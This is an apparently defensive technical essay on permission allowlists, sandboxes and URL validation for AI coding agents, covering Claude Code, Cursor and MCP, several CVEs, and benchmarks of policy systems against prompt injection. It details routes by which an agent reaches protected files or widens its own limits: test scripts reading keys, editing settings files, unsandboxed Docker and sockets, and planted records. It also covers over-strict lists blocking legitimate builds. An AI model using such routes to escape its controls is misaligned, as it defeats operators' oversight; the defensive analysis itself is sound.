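A wrapper is a program that runs another command, for example with a time limit. Claude Code removes a fixed set of wrappers before checking a command against its rules, so users don't need a separate rule for each wrapper. `docker exec`, `npx` and `devbox run` also run other commands but aren't in the set, so an allow rule such as `devbox run *` permits any command that follows `devbox run`. Anthropic advises writing a rule for each inner command instead.

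Like Joshi's design, Claude Code applies a stricter test for approving a command than for refusing one. An allow rule still applies if the command first sets one of a few harmless environment variables, but not if it sets any other. A deny rule applies whichever variables the command sets, and also when the forbidden command is nested inside another.

Claude Code asks for permission before running `sort`, `find` or `git` with an unquoted asterisk, because the shell might expand the asterisk to a file name that looks like a dangerous option. It runs `ls *.ts` without asking because every option of `ls` is read-only.

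Anthropic calls rules meant to constrain a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule that should limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses. The rule doesn't match if an option comes before the address, the address uses a different protocol, or a variable holds the address. Such a miss is only an inconvenience in an allow rule, but in a deny rule it can let through a command that the rule was meant to block. An allow rule that ends in a wildcard can also match too much, because the wildcard accepts further options or a second address.

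In Docker's permission rules, a trailing wildcard matches any characters, so a rule that permits `ls*` also permits `lsof`, a different program. Claude Code's rules behave the same way unless the user puts a space before the asterisk. Anthropic states that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because another form of the command can run the same program.

For web requests, Anthropic suggests blocking `curl` and similar programs and using a separate fetch tool that takes a URL as its argument. The validator then only has to parse a URL, which is much simpler than parsing a shell command.

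### Web addresses

A list of permitted websites usually contains hosts, the part of a web address that names the server. As with paths, checking the text of the whole address against the list is unreliable. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052*, Claude Code's fetch tool once accepted any address that began with a trusted site's name. An attacker could register a longer name with the same beginning, and Claude Code might then send requests there without the user's consent. Version 1.0.111 fixed this.

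The fault resembles the one that confused `project` with `project-old`, except that the most general part of a host name comes last rather than first, as it does in a path. Whoever controls `example.com` also controls `docs.example.com`, but not `example.com.attacker.test`, which belongs to whoever controls `attacker.test`. Checking only that the name ends in `example.com` is also wrong, because `notexample.com` passes. An address can also include a user name before the host, separated by an @ sign, so `example.com@attacker.test` leads to `attacker.test`.

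The fix is to parse the address, extract the host, and compare it as a whole or label by label. The fetch tool should then build its request from the parsed parts. If it parses the original text again with a different library, the two libraries may extract different hosts, just as a checker and a shell may parse the same string into different commands.

In Anthropic's rules for the fetch tool, `example.com` covers only that host. The wildcard `*.example.com` covers every subdomain at any depth, but not `example.com` itself. Matching ignores capitalization and a final dot, since neither changes the destination. A wildcard at the end, as in `example.*`, can't extend across a dot, so it doesn't match `example.evil.com`, but it does match `example.org`, which may have a different owner from `example.com`. A subdomain wildcard is also risky when a hosting service gives every customer a subdomain,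 because it permits all of those customers' sites.

A permitted server can redirect the client to another address, as link shorteners do. If the fetch tool follows redirects automatically, the validator checks only the first address. The tool should instead stop at each redirect and submit the new address to the same check. This does not help when a permitted server fetches another page itself and returns the contents, because the validator has no second address to check.

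A host name that passes validation can still lead to the wrong machine. Before connecting, the client looks up the name's numerical address, which the owner of the name controls. That address may belong to the agent's own machine or to a private network behind the company's firewall, so the agent's request could reach an internal service that the attacker can't contact directly. This requires a dishonest or compromised owner if the list allows only a few trusted hosts, but an attacker can register a suitable name if the filter uses a broad wildcard or a denylist.

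To prevent this, the tool can look up the name, refuse private and local addresses, and connect to the exact address it checked. This matters because a second lookup might return a different address, just as a directory might be swapped after it is checked. The tool has to repeat the procedure for every redirect. If the request goes through a proxy that looks up the name itself, the proxy has to enforce the check. Operators who want the agent to use an internal service can list that service's address explicitly.

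### Can the checker parse it as the consumer will?

A useful test for any parameter is whether the validator interprets it the same way as the program that receives it. An account number passes easily because the validator and the payment system can compare the same characters. A web address passes if the tool connects using the same URL components and IP address that the validator checked. A full shell command usually fails, although a small subset of the shell language can pass if the validator also knows each program's options.

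The same test helps with parameters unrelated to shells. If a tool accepts a whole database query, the validator has to parse it exactly as that database would. If the developer writes the query in advance and the model supplies only a customer number, the database can receive that number separately as data, much as `grep` receives the search text.

Passing the test is not enough if the value is a general-purpose program. A validator can parse a Python script with Python's own parser and still fail to determine which files the script will open, because that may depend on what the script reads while running. For such values, an exact parse can't replace a limit on the running process.

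## Routes to the same file that skip the check

The second premise of the argument for allowlists is that every route to the protected resource goes through the check. This is an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. A route is any chain of programs that ends in an operation on the resource. The principle holds for the production key only if every route to it that the agent can start includes a check that would block that route.

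Suppose the operator's policy permits `read_file` and `write_file` inside the project, and also permits `run_tests`. The containment check works correctly, so a direct request for `/srv/agent/keys/deploy.pem` fails. The model then uses `write_file` to add a test that opens the key and prints it, and calls `run_tests`. The validator permits both calls because the first has a path inside the project and the second has no arguments. The test runner starts Python, which opens the key with the agent account's permissions, and the printed key enters the conversation.

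The key's path appeared only in the `content` parameter, which the policy leaves unconstrained. Searching `content` for forbidden paths wouldn't help much, since a program can assemble a path while it runs. Even without an attacker, a model trying to find out why a deployment failed might write a test that reads the key. The operator wanted to protect a directory, but the rule covers only one tool.

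### Two layers in Claude Code

Claude Code checks permission rules in its own process before a tool runs, and the operating system can enforce a sandbox around shell commands. The University of Vermont's support article *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that the built-in file tools and the shell can both reach the same files, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. It says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

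The table compares three ways to protect `/srv/agent/keys`, each used alone: a deny rule for the `Read` tool, a sandbox entry that denies reading, and a container that holds all of Claude Code but not the keys. The results follow from Anthropic's documentation.

| Route to the key | `Read` deny rule | Sandbox around shell commands | Container around Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The `Read` tool | blocked | open | blocked |
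| `cat` with the file's name | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| A recursive search started in the keys directory | open | blocked | blocked |
| A Python test that opens the file | open | blocked | blocked |
| A local MCP server that Claude Code starts | open | open | blocked |

The deny rule covers `cat` because Claude Code recognizes some common file commands and checks the files they name. A recursive search doesn't name the files it opens, so the rule misses it. Anthropic has extended the coverage, adding redirected input in version 2.1.257 and the files that `tee` writes in version 2.1.269. The recognized commands therefore work like a denylist of routes, and any program missing from the list gets through.

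Other descriptions of these layers differ. The University of Vermont lists `cat` only under the sandbox, and *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives `cat` as an example of something a `Read` rule can't stop. Sources also disagree about overlapping sandbox entries. The University of Vermont writes that an entry allowing reads overrides one denying them, as Anthropic's documentation did in May 2026. In the October version, Anthropic states that the entry with the narrower path applies. If an operator allows `/srv/agent` and denies `/srv/agent/keys`, a sandboxed script can read the key under the older rule but not the newer one. The safest way to settle such questions is to put a dummy file in the denied directory and try to read it by each route on the installed version.

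When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths from its permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so one `Read` deny rule blocks the first four routes in the table. It doesn't block the last one, because local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, also run this way. To confine a server, the operator can run all of Claude Code in a container or start the server through Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies the same operating system limits to any process.

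### Roots do not confine a tool server

MCP's roots feature does not reliably close the last route, because roots are advisory in the current Model Context Protocol specification. A server requests the list of roots, and the client returns the directories it considers relevant. The specification says that servers "should" respect roots and check paths against them, but it uses "must" for firm requirements. A server that never requests the list doesn't receive it. An earlier guide from the Model Context Protocol (2025) said that actual security had to come from the operating system, through file permissions or sandboxing.

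Roots don't restrict a server that ignores them, but some documentation suggests they do. Adobe's *Using roots to enforce scope*, updated in May 2026, advises developers to configure roots "as strict security boundaries". Model Context Protocol's *Roots*, the page for the protocol's Ruby library, describes them as the boundaries of where a server can operate. Adobe's advice to keep roots narrow is sensible, and a cooperative server will follow them. But an operator who took either page literally might install an untrusted server and expect the roots to contain it.

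The July 2026 revision deprecated roots, but they will stay in the specification for at least twelve months. Van Gent cites low adoption as one reason and adds that removing roots stops clients from disclosing their directory layout to servers. The specification recommends passing directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or server configuration instead.

The model chooses the value of a tool parameter, so a directory passed that way needs validation like any other argument. The operator, by contrast, writes the server configuration, such as the MCP Filesystem server's list of allowed directories. That list limits access if the server checks paths against it correctly. If the operator doesn't trust the server to do this, something outside the server has to enforce the limit.

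### How the operating system enforces a list of directories

Every request to open a file goes through the kernel, so a sandbox can apply one list of directories to a process and everything it starts. The operator doesn't have to find every route to a file in advance.

On Linux, one way to do this is Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself without administrator rights. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes the procedure. For an agent's shell, it would go like this:

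1. The launcher lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as reading, writing and running files.
2. It opens each permitted directory and adds a rule that says which kinds of access to allow there.
3. It gives up the ability to gain further privileges and applies the rules to itself.
4. It starts the shell, which inherits the rules, as does every program that the shell starts.

In the running example, the rules might be:

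```text
Controlled: read, write, run, create, delete, truncate
/usr                  read, run
/srv/agent/project    read, write, create, delete, truncate
```

Python needs `/usr` for its interpreter and libraries, so a process's allowlist is usually longer than a file tool's. When the test tries to open the production key, the kernel refuses because no rule on the path to the key grants read access. A symbolic link or a `..` step doesn't change this, because the kernel applies the rules to the location it reaches. The test can add restrictions to itself but can't remove the ones it inherited.

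Landlock denies by default only the kinds of access listed in the first step. If the launcher omits writing from that list, confined programs can write anywhere that the account can. The exception is moving or linking a file into another directory, which Landlock blocks unless a rule allows it, even if it isn't listed. Even with such a rule, a program can't move or link a file to a place where the program would have more access to that file. A confined script therefore can't create a hard link inside the project to the key, but it can still use one that another process made earlier.

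Salaün lists changing a file's permissions or owner among the actions that Landlock can't currently restrict. If the agent's account owns the key file, a confined script couldn't read the key but could make it readable to other users on the machine. The rules also don't affect files that the launcher opened before applying them, so the launcher should close any that the shell doesn't need.

A mount namespace instead gives a process its own view of the directory tree. According to Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)*, a new namespace starts with a copy of the existing mounts, so creating one doesn't hide anything. Bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses on Linux, starts with an empty tree and adds only the directories in its arguments. If these are `/usr` and the project, `/srv/agent/keys` doesn't exist inside the sandbox. The `shared` link then has no target, and swapping a directory for a link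 to the keys wouldn't expose them.

In Bubblewrap's documentation, one developer objects to how Firejail, another sandboxing program, matches paths. The developer considers path allowlists a bad idea because users can manipulate paths in so many ways. Someone still has to choose which directories go into a Bubblewrap sandbox, and the documentation warns that the protection depends entirely on the arguments passed to Bubblewrap. Salaün is more skeptical of namespaces, because they lack fine-grained controls and their complexity can itself cause security problems.

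On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. Seatbelt checks the resolved path, so a rule must name `/private/tmp` rather than `/tmp`, which links to it. Anthropic's runtime forbids writes to Git's hook directories, which hold scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS this covers even a repository that the agent downloads during the session, because Seatbelt applies its rules at each write. On Linux the runtime builds the list of forbidden paths at launch, so it doesn't protect hooks in a repository added later.

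Containers combine namespaces with a separate set of system files but share the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel still hasn't reached the host. In both, the allowed directories are mainly the ones the operator mounts. If the operator mounts `/srv/agent` for convenience, the keys stored there are also exposed inside the container or virtual machine.

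### Gaps in the sandbox

A sandbox covers all the routes only if it is running, restricts the right operations, and stops confined processes from reaching the file through unconfined ones.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When the user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. But according to Anthropic's description of the defaults, these commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories, so the default for reading is a denylist. The Python test could still open the production key unless the operator had specifically denied it.

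Turning on the sandbox can make that test easier to run. In its auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, because the sandbox is meant to limit the damage. The test command, which the user might have had to approve before, now runs immediately and can still read the key. To keep the command from reading the key, the operator can deny reads in `/srv` and allow them in `/srv/agent/project`, which works because the narrower entry applies. Another setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading home directories and mounted volumes, but it probably wouldn't protect these keys, since `/srv` is usually neither.

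Codex has stricter defaults for writes. According to UT Austin, a fresh installation confines writes to the workspace and blocks network access. The slides distinguish the setting for what the agent can touch from the setting for when it must ask, which are easy to confuse. An operator who lets the agent ask less often should check that the access limits still protect whatever the questions used to protect.

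The sandbox may also fail to start. By default, Claude Code runs shell commands unconfined if a required component is missing or if it is running on native Windows. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Similarly, the example code in Salaün's documentation prints an error and continues if the kernel doesn't support Landlock. He recommends this approach, arguing that partial protection is better than none. That makes sense for a program that restricts itself in case it has a bug, but an agent should fail closed if its operator has dropped approval prompts because the sandbox is there.

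Even when Claude Code's sandbox is working, some commands can run outside it. Users can exclude commands that can't run inside the sandbox, and the agent can set a parameter in the call to request that a failed command be retried outside it. Docker is a common exclusion. `docker compose` starts containers according to a file in the project, so if the user excludes it, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker act on it outside. Anthropic warns that excluding a command covers everything the program can do with the user's full access.

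A confined process can also request help from an unconfined service through a socket, a channel programs use to communicate. Access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a process access to the host, because Docker will start containers with whatever directories the process specifies. Bubblewrap's documentation describes a similar problem with D-Bus, a Linux messaging system through which a program can get the system's service manager to run commands. In both cases the kernel correctly confines the process, but the service uses its own broader access on the process's behalf, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Current versions of Landlock can restrict connections to such sockets, but only if the launcher lists that kind of access. An inventory of routes therefore has to include the services a process can contact as well as the files it can open.

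### Isolation or value checks first

Trail of Bits recommends sandboxing as the primary control for agents that run commands. This is persuasive for files and programs because the kernel acts on the file that a program tries to open, even if a checker misread the shell command or overlooked one of the program's options. A validator has to be right about every tool that can open a file, but a sandbox uses one list for all of them, so a new program in `/usr` needs no new rule. Getting that list right still takes work, as Trail of Bits acknowledges, because it has to permit legitimate tasks.

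Value checks are necessary where the harm depends on what a permitted request means. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* explains that Landlock controls access to kernel objects and leaves the filtering of system call arguments to another mechanism. A customer's account isn't a kernel object, as a file or socket is, so Landlock can't control access to it.

Suppose the operator adds a `refund` tool with the parameters `customer` and `amount`. One call refunds a customer who returned a faulty product, and another sends the same amount to an attacker. Both calls connect to the same payment server on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Landlock can allow or refuse the port. The proxy that filters traffic from Claude Code's sandboxed commands can allow or refuse the server's name, but it doesn't decrypt the traffic by default. Either control permits both refunds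 or blocks both. A validator can tell them apart because it receives the `customer` value before encryption.

Mellafe Zuvic's payout test has the same structure. Changing the account didn't require access to a forbidden file or an unusual server, so a sandbox that allowed the agent's normal work would also have allowed the change.

If isolation relies on a proxy to decrypt the traffic and compare the customer number with a list, the proxy is validating values, and it has to parse the request just as the payment server will. The payment company could do the same validation itself, which would be better still, since every refund has to go through its server.

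The two arguments mostly concern different resources. Isolation is the better primary control for files outside the project, programs, and network hosts that the agent has no reason to contact. Value checks have to be the main control for refunds, payout accounts, message recipients and records in a shared database. Files inside the project need both. A sandbox keeps every program within the directory, and narrower rules can protect particular files there, but neither prevents edits to permitted files that the user didn't want.

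So the right order depends on the agent. Trail of Bits' advice seems right for an agent that edits code and runs tests. But a sandbox wouldn't prevent most of the harm that could come from an agent that only issues refunds through a fixed tool, with no shell or file access.

When an agent does both jobs, the value check depends on the sandbox. If the password for the payment service is in a file or environment variable that shell commands can read, a test script can send a refund directly and skip the check on `customer`. The operator should give the password only to the refund tool's server, run that server outside the sandbox, and block shell commands from connecting to the payment service. Anthropic's cloud sessions handle GitHub access similarly. A proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's access token, and programs inside receive only a limited-scope credential.

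## Who writes the list and who can change it

The third premise of the argument for allowlists is that the party the list restricts can't change it. An agent that edits its own policy file breaks this premise. Cursor had a less obvious version of this fault, in which an argument in an ordinary tool call widened the limit on that same call.

Before version 3.0, Cursor ran its agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, and the sandbox let each command write to its working directory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, the agent could set that directory through the `working_directory` parameter. If the model named a directory outside the workspace, the sandbox made that directory writable. An attacker who controlled the model could then overwrite sensitive files, including the helper program that confined later commands, and needed nothing from the user but a harmless request.

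In the running example, suppose `run_shell` gains an optional `working_directory` parameter, and a sandbox lets each command write to the project directory and to the directory the command starts in. A call that starts in `/srv/agent/keys` can then overwrite the production key, even though the operator listed only the project directory. The decision rule assumes that somebody fixes each permitted set before the call arrives. Here the set depends on an argument in the call, so a call can gain write access to a directory by naming it as the working directory.

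To fix this, the program should determine the writable directories from the operator's settings alone, then check the working directory against them like any other path. NVD classifies the flaw as path traversal, and a containment check on `working_directory` would have stopped it. But developers usually look for path traversal in parameters that name a file to open. They can search more thoroughly by listing everything the sandbox or validator reads to decide what to permit, then finding out who sets each item. A project name or an environment variable is just as risky as a working directory if the model can set it and the program uses it to choose a policy.

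### Settings files inside the project

Many permission lists are stored in the directory that the agent edits. Chen and Lin found 24,453 public repositories with denylists for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex, all in per-project settings files. Copilot CLI and Antigravity keep their lists in the user's home directory or take them from the command line. A per-project file lets colleagues share the same rules and lets version control record every change. But the agent can change the file with `write_file` unless the product specifically protects it.

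Protecting particular files inside a writable directory amounts to a denylist, and developers have repeatedly left files off it. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes how GitHub Copilot could change a project's editor settings without approval, so injected text could lead to code running on the user's machine. Cursor asked before editing such a file, but versions before 1.3.9 let the agent create one without asking, according to the vulnerability database GCVE. Cursor fixed that, but NVD reports that until version 1.7 the agent could still write to a workspace file, which holds similar settings. NVD's *CVE-2025-58372 Detail* describes the same gap in Roo Code, which protected the editor's settings folder but not its workspace files.

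Most of these files contained editor commands or settings, not permission rules. They affect the premise in the same way, because the agent still escaped its limits by writing somewhere it was allowed to write. Developers also can't find every sensitive file by checking only their own product's settings. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-48124* describes a flaw in which Cursor ran commands from a Claude Code settings file that an agent could create. Cursor 3.0.0 fixed the flaw.

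The operator's policy is safer outside every directory that the agent's tools and shell commands can write to, preferably under a different user account. If a project needs its own rules, the program can let the project's file narrow the operator's list but never widen it. An agent that edits the file can then only restrict itself further. If a file contains commands that an editor runs automatically, the editor should ignore the file until a person has approved its exact contents, and ask again whenever the contents change.

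### Approvals saved as rules

When a program prompts the user to approve a call, it often offers to save the answer. Choosing "always allow" adds an entry to the list. The model can't add the entry itself, but its calls determine which entries the user considers, and when.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as the most common way for products to reduce approval fatigue, and the one with the worst long-term security, because each click adds to what is permitted. A click is also weak evidence of what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study concludes that a program shouldn't treat repeated approval as a wish to automate the decision.

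The approval prompt may not show what a new allowlist entry will permit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, including 31 in which the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run a project's Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Saving the approval is worse, because the agent can later edit the script and run the new version without another prompt.

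Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one call from approving similar calls for the session or longer, which helps if users notice the difference. A program can also save the exact arguments instead of a broad pattern and delete the entry when the session ends. For a command that runs a file, it can make the approval valid only while the file's contents stay the same. None of this works if the agent can edit the saved entries.

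### Five ways to produce a list

An operator can write a list by hand, but this requires predicting what the agent will need, which ordinary users find hard. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants chose whether to allow, forbid or be asked about broad categories of action. Only 26 of their 140 rules allowed or forbade actions in advance, and the other 114 left the decision until the action came up. The agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

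The categories were part of the problem, because three of them mixed necessary and unwanted actions. But only 10 of 35 participants forbade the private data category, even though every action in it was unwanted. The study suggests that more specific rules, based on a recipient or an amount, might make it easier to decide in advance. Limits on arguments can express such rules.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns an organization's existing written policy, such as an airline's rules about which bookings staff may change, into rules for tool calls. A program splits the document into clauses, and a language model makes five attempts at proposing rules for them, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary code then checks whether each proposed rule can work with the agent's tools, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the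 five attempts produced. Applying the finished rules to a call doesn't involve a model.

The checks are necessary because the model's rules were often unusable. One clause required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the resulting rule blocked the two tools that perform authentication. In a test without any of the checks, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 for a retailer couldn't function. But the checks can't detect clauses that the model missed, and the compiler proposed rules for only 8 of the retailer's 12 policy sections.

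*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the policy as a Python function, and formal conditions the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous in the original request, or chooses an interpretation itself if no user is available. It then generates tests and revises the code until they pass. Finally, a program verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the conditions, and if it fails, the model revises the code again. The proof doesn't show that the conditions match what the user wanted. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to check this.

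A system can also learn limits from past runs, as *Agent-Sentry* does in three steps. First, a classifier decides most cases from the sequence of calls and where each argument came from. An allowlist of argument values then handles calls that the classifier finds ambiguous, and a language model judges whatever remains. In the version that uses a trained classifier, the allowlist settled only 0.8% of decisions. The alternative version uses rules mined from recorded runs, and that step allows by default any call that matches none of them.

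Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, don't list argument values at all. For each call, a model answers five fixed questions:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

The model must choose each answer from a short set of values. A fixed list of rules then determines whether the call is allowed, based on the combination of answers. The call is refused if no rule matches or an answer is invalid. The operator's list stays the same from task to task, but a model determines which rule applies.

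### What the limits stop and what they cost

The table gives results for each approach, with arrows pointing from the result without the defense to the result with it. The hand-written example is Progent, an existing system that checks tool calls against rules about their arguments. *Agent-Sentry* tested Progent with a policy written once per agent. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo with longer and more open-ended tasks. Agent Security Bench covers ten simulated agents and several kinds of attack, including instructions planted in an agent's memory.

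| Source of the limits | Test | Successful attacks | Legitimate work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand (Progent) | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, recorded runs | 100% → 11.6% | 93.7% of harmless runs allowed |
| Compiled from a policy document (NOMOS) | AgentDojo, four suites | 7.3–70.5% → 0.0–3.6% | 75.0–90.5% → 14.3–70.8% of tasks completed |
| Generated as checked code (VeriGuard) | Agent Security Bench, four models | 49.9–63.7% → 0% | 57.1–85.1% of tasks completed under attack |
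| Learned from past runs (Agent-Sentry, mined rules) | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, recorded runs | 100% → 6.8% | 87.1% of harmless runs allowed |
| Inferred from the request (MetaPermit, Qwen3-235B) | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 26.5% → 0.0% | 62.4% → 50.1% of tasks completed under attack |

These rows aren't a ranking, because the tests used different baselines. The tests of Progent and Agent-Sentry replayed attacks that had already succeeded, so their attack success rate starts at 100%. The other tests counted every attempt, including those the model would have ignored anyway. A replay also can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a refusal and finished the task another way.

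Agent-Sentry reports blocking 94.3% of successful attacks and allowing 95.1% of harmless runs, but the system was tested on the same runs it learned from. The table uses its results on held-out runs, which are worse. With the trained classifier, the system allowed only 69.1% of harmless held-out runs, partly because it had too few examples to learn from. An operator who deploys an agent for a new job would also start with too few examples.

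VeriGuard's zero successful attacks are weak evidence for the value of formal proof. Miculicich and colleagues also stopped every attack by asking a model directly whether each action complied with the policy. This approach completed fewer legitimate tasks, averaging 40.2% to 68.3% depending on the model, compared with 57.1% to 85.1% for VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verifier.

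NOMOS's effect on task completion depends on the kind of work. When there was no attack, completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in the banking tasks, a difference small enough to be chance, and from 90.5% to 14.3% in the Slack tasks. The Slack rules allow a message or web request only if the user named its destination, but legitimate tasks often involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading. With an earlier version of these rules, the agent completed 57.1% of tasks, but 15 of 105 attacks got through because one rule checked a parameter that several tools didn't have. Fixing that rule stopped all 15 attacks but lowered completion to 14.3%.

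AgentDojo has no policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own and revised the banking policy after examining harmless runs. Their results on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, are more independent because that benchmark supplies its own policies. Among calls that changed an airline booking, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. Task completion rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, because many of the prohibited changes would have made the task fail. The compiled rules also did slightly better than 16 hand-written rules, with which the agent completed 42.8% of tasks.

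MetaPermit has a different weakness in that it can give different answers to the same call. Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorization queries 20 times each, and only 42% of the queries got the same final decision every time. That was better than the 32% for a model that decided directly, but an operator who tests such a system once still can't assume that it will make the same decision again.

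### The circularity objection

*Agent-Sentry* criticizes systems in which a model derives the policy from untrusted content. Text that steers the agent toward a harmful call might also steer the model toward a policy that permits it, so the check would not block the call. Mellafe Zuvic avoids this problem by requiring that no part of ScopeGate's policy come from a model, but people must then write all of it.

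The reply is that a model can write the limits safely if it doesn't see the attacker's text, either because it works from trusted input alone or because it finishes before the agent reads anything else. Ma and colleagues describe several earlier systems that take this approach. Conseca generates a policy for each task from isolated, trusted context. CaMeL uses one model to plan from the user's request and a separate, restricted one to process untrusted data. IPIGuard has a model plan the permitted sequence of tools before the agent reads outside content.

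The systems differ in how fully they meet the condition:

| System | When it sets the limits | Can untrusted text affect them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conseca, CaMeL, IPIGuard | at the start of a task | not the initial policy or plan |
| Progent with model-written policies | at the start of a task, with later updates | it can affect updates, but loosening the policy requires the user's approval |
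| NOMOS | before deployment | not the rules, but planted records could add a permitted recipient |
| VeriGuard | before deployment | not the code, but it can affect the values that the code checks |
| Agent-Sentry | from earlier runs | yes, if a harmful run enters the records as harmless |
| MetaPermit | rules before deployment, answers at each call | not the rules, but it can affect the answers |

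NOMOS shows how an attacker might change a list without editing the policy. One of its banking rules permits payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. An attacker who sends the user a small payment could appear in that history and become a permitted recipient. Yu and colleagues point out this risk, which AgentDojo's attacks can't test because they don't create new records. An operator could reduce the risk by permitting payments only to people the user has paid before.

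In VeriGuard, a model reads the agent's data at run time to fill in the policy function's arguments. If injected text makes that model report the wrong recipient, even a proved function will check the wrong value. The validator should take the arguments directly from the tool call wherever it can. A version of Agent-Sentry's own objection also applies to Agent-Sentry, because its final judge reads excerpts of untrusted text and the agent's model reports where each argument came from. Agent-Sentry checks those reports against the text but acknowledges that it still depends on them.

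Ma and colleagues state that retrieved text can't affect MetaPermit's first two answers, because those questions concern only the user's request. But in their experiments, one model produced all five answers together from input that included earlier tool results. When the researchers added text designed to produce permissive answers to 95 harmful calls, the answer about whether the user wanted an action became permissive in two of them, and the answer about clarity in one. Ordinary variation between runs could explain so few changes. Still, keeping retrieved text from affecting these answers would require a separate model call that receives only the request. None of the 95 calls got through, mainly because the model still judged that their arguments didn't match the request.

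Trusted input also often lacks the value that the policy needs. Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a model writing the policy for each request. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%. All 16 remaining successful attacks involved requests that didn't name the recipient's account, such as one to pay the bill in a particular file. A policy based on that request can't specify the right account number, so it let the attacker's number through even though nobody had corrupted the policy.

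NOMOS refused the attacker's payment in that task, but it also refused the legitimate one, because the correct account number also appeared only in the bill. The system can't get both cases right from the request alone. It has to ask the user, consult a trusted record such as a list of suppliers, or let a model judge the untrusted document.

Limits set before the agent starts reading also work badly for some tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-235B, CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn's three suites, where later steps often depend on what the agent finds. IPIGuard completed 0.3% to 12.2%, depending on the suite. These comparisons need some caution because Ma and colleagues built a competing system, but MetaPermit also completed only 9.3% to 19.2%, compared with 45.1% to 69.1% for an unprotected agent.

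The objection therefore seems right about policies that a model can loosen after reading untrusted text, but not about all model-written policies. A model can reasonably draft the rules before deployment if a person reviews them and ordinary code enforces them. If a value appears only in untrusted material, it is safer to have the user approve it or to match it against a trusted record than to ask another model.

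### When a tight list blocks legitimate work

Build tools often need files outside the project. Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, uses `~/.rustup` and `~/.cargo` in the user's home directory. In *Allowlist for non-workspace file access in strict mode*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, svenknobloch describes an agent whose strict mode blocked access to both directories. Cargo failed, so the agent couldn't build the project or test its changes. The user wanted to permit those directories without giving the agent access to the whole system.

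That is a sensible request, but even those two entries may be too broad. `~/.cargo` can contain a token for publishing packages, and it usually contains programs that the user also runs outside the sandbox. An agent that can write to the whole directory could replace one of those programs. A narrower solution is to let the agent read and run the installed tools, and set `CARGO_HOME` so that Cargo stores its downloads in a directory made for the agent. Most people don't know Cargo well enough to do this when a build fails, so they're likely to add the whole directory or turn off strict mode.

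Even a low rate of wrong refusals is noticeable over a long task. If a validator wrongly refused 1% of legitimate calls, independently of one another, a task with 100 legitimate calls would have about a 63% chance of at least one wrong refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a denial, so a refusal can also lead to more requests. In products that ask the user, each attempt may produce another prompt.

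People respond to strict limits by loosening them, and a list they turn off protects them less than a looser one they keep. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent's actions had run with automatic approval. Some users chose a mode that permits everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial products often offer only one other option, automatic review by a model that users have little or no control over.

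Saltzer and Schroeder argued for denying by default because people quickly notice a wrong refusal. This works well if the operator then adds only the missing entry. But someone in a hurry may add a whole home directory, and no later error will show that the entry is too broad. So lists tend to grow, even when every change starts with a real need.

An operator can catch some wrong refusals before a list goes live by replaying recorded calls against it. Yu and colleagues did this with a rule compiled from a telephone company's policy, which required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule passed all the structural checks, but it did the opposite of the policy and blocked payment requests for overdue bills. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in the recordings of successful tasks.

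Replaying doesn't catch every mistake. The airline's policy prohibited changing basic economy flights but allowed cabin upgrades, and the same tool performed both. The compiled rule and the researchers' hand-written rule both blocked upgrades as well. The researchers found the mistake when they checked individual refusals against the policy. Neither the replay nor a comparison of the two sets of rules had exposed it.

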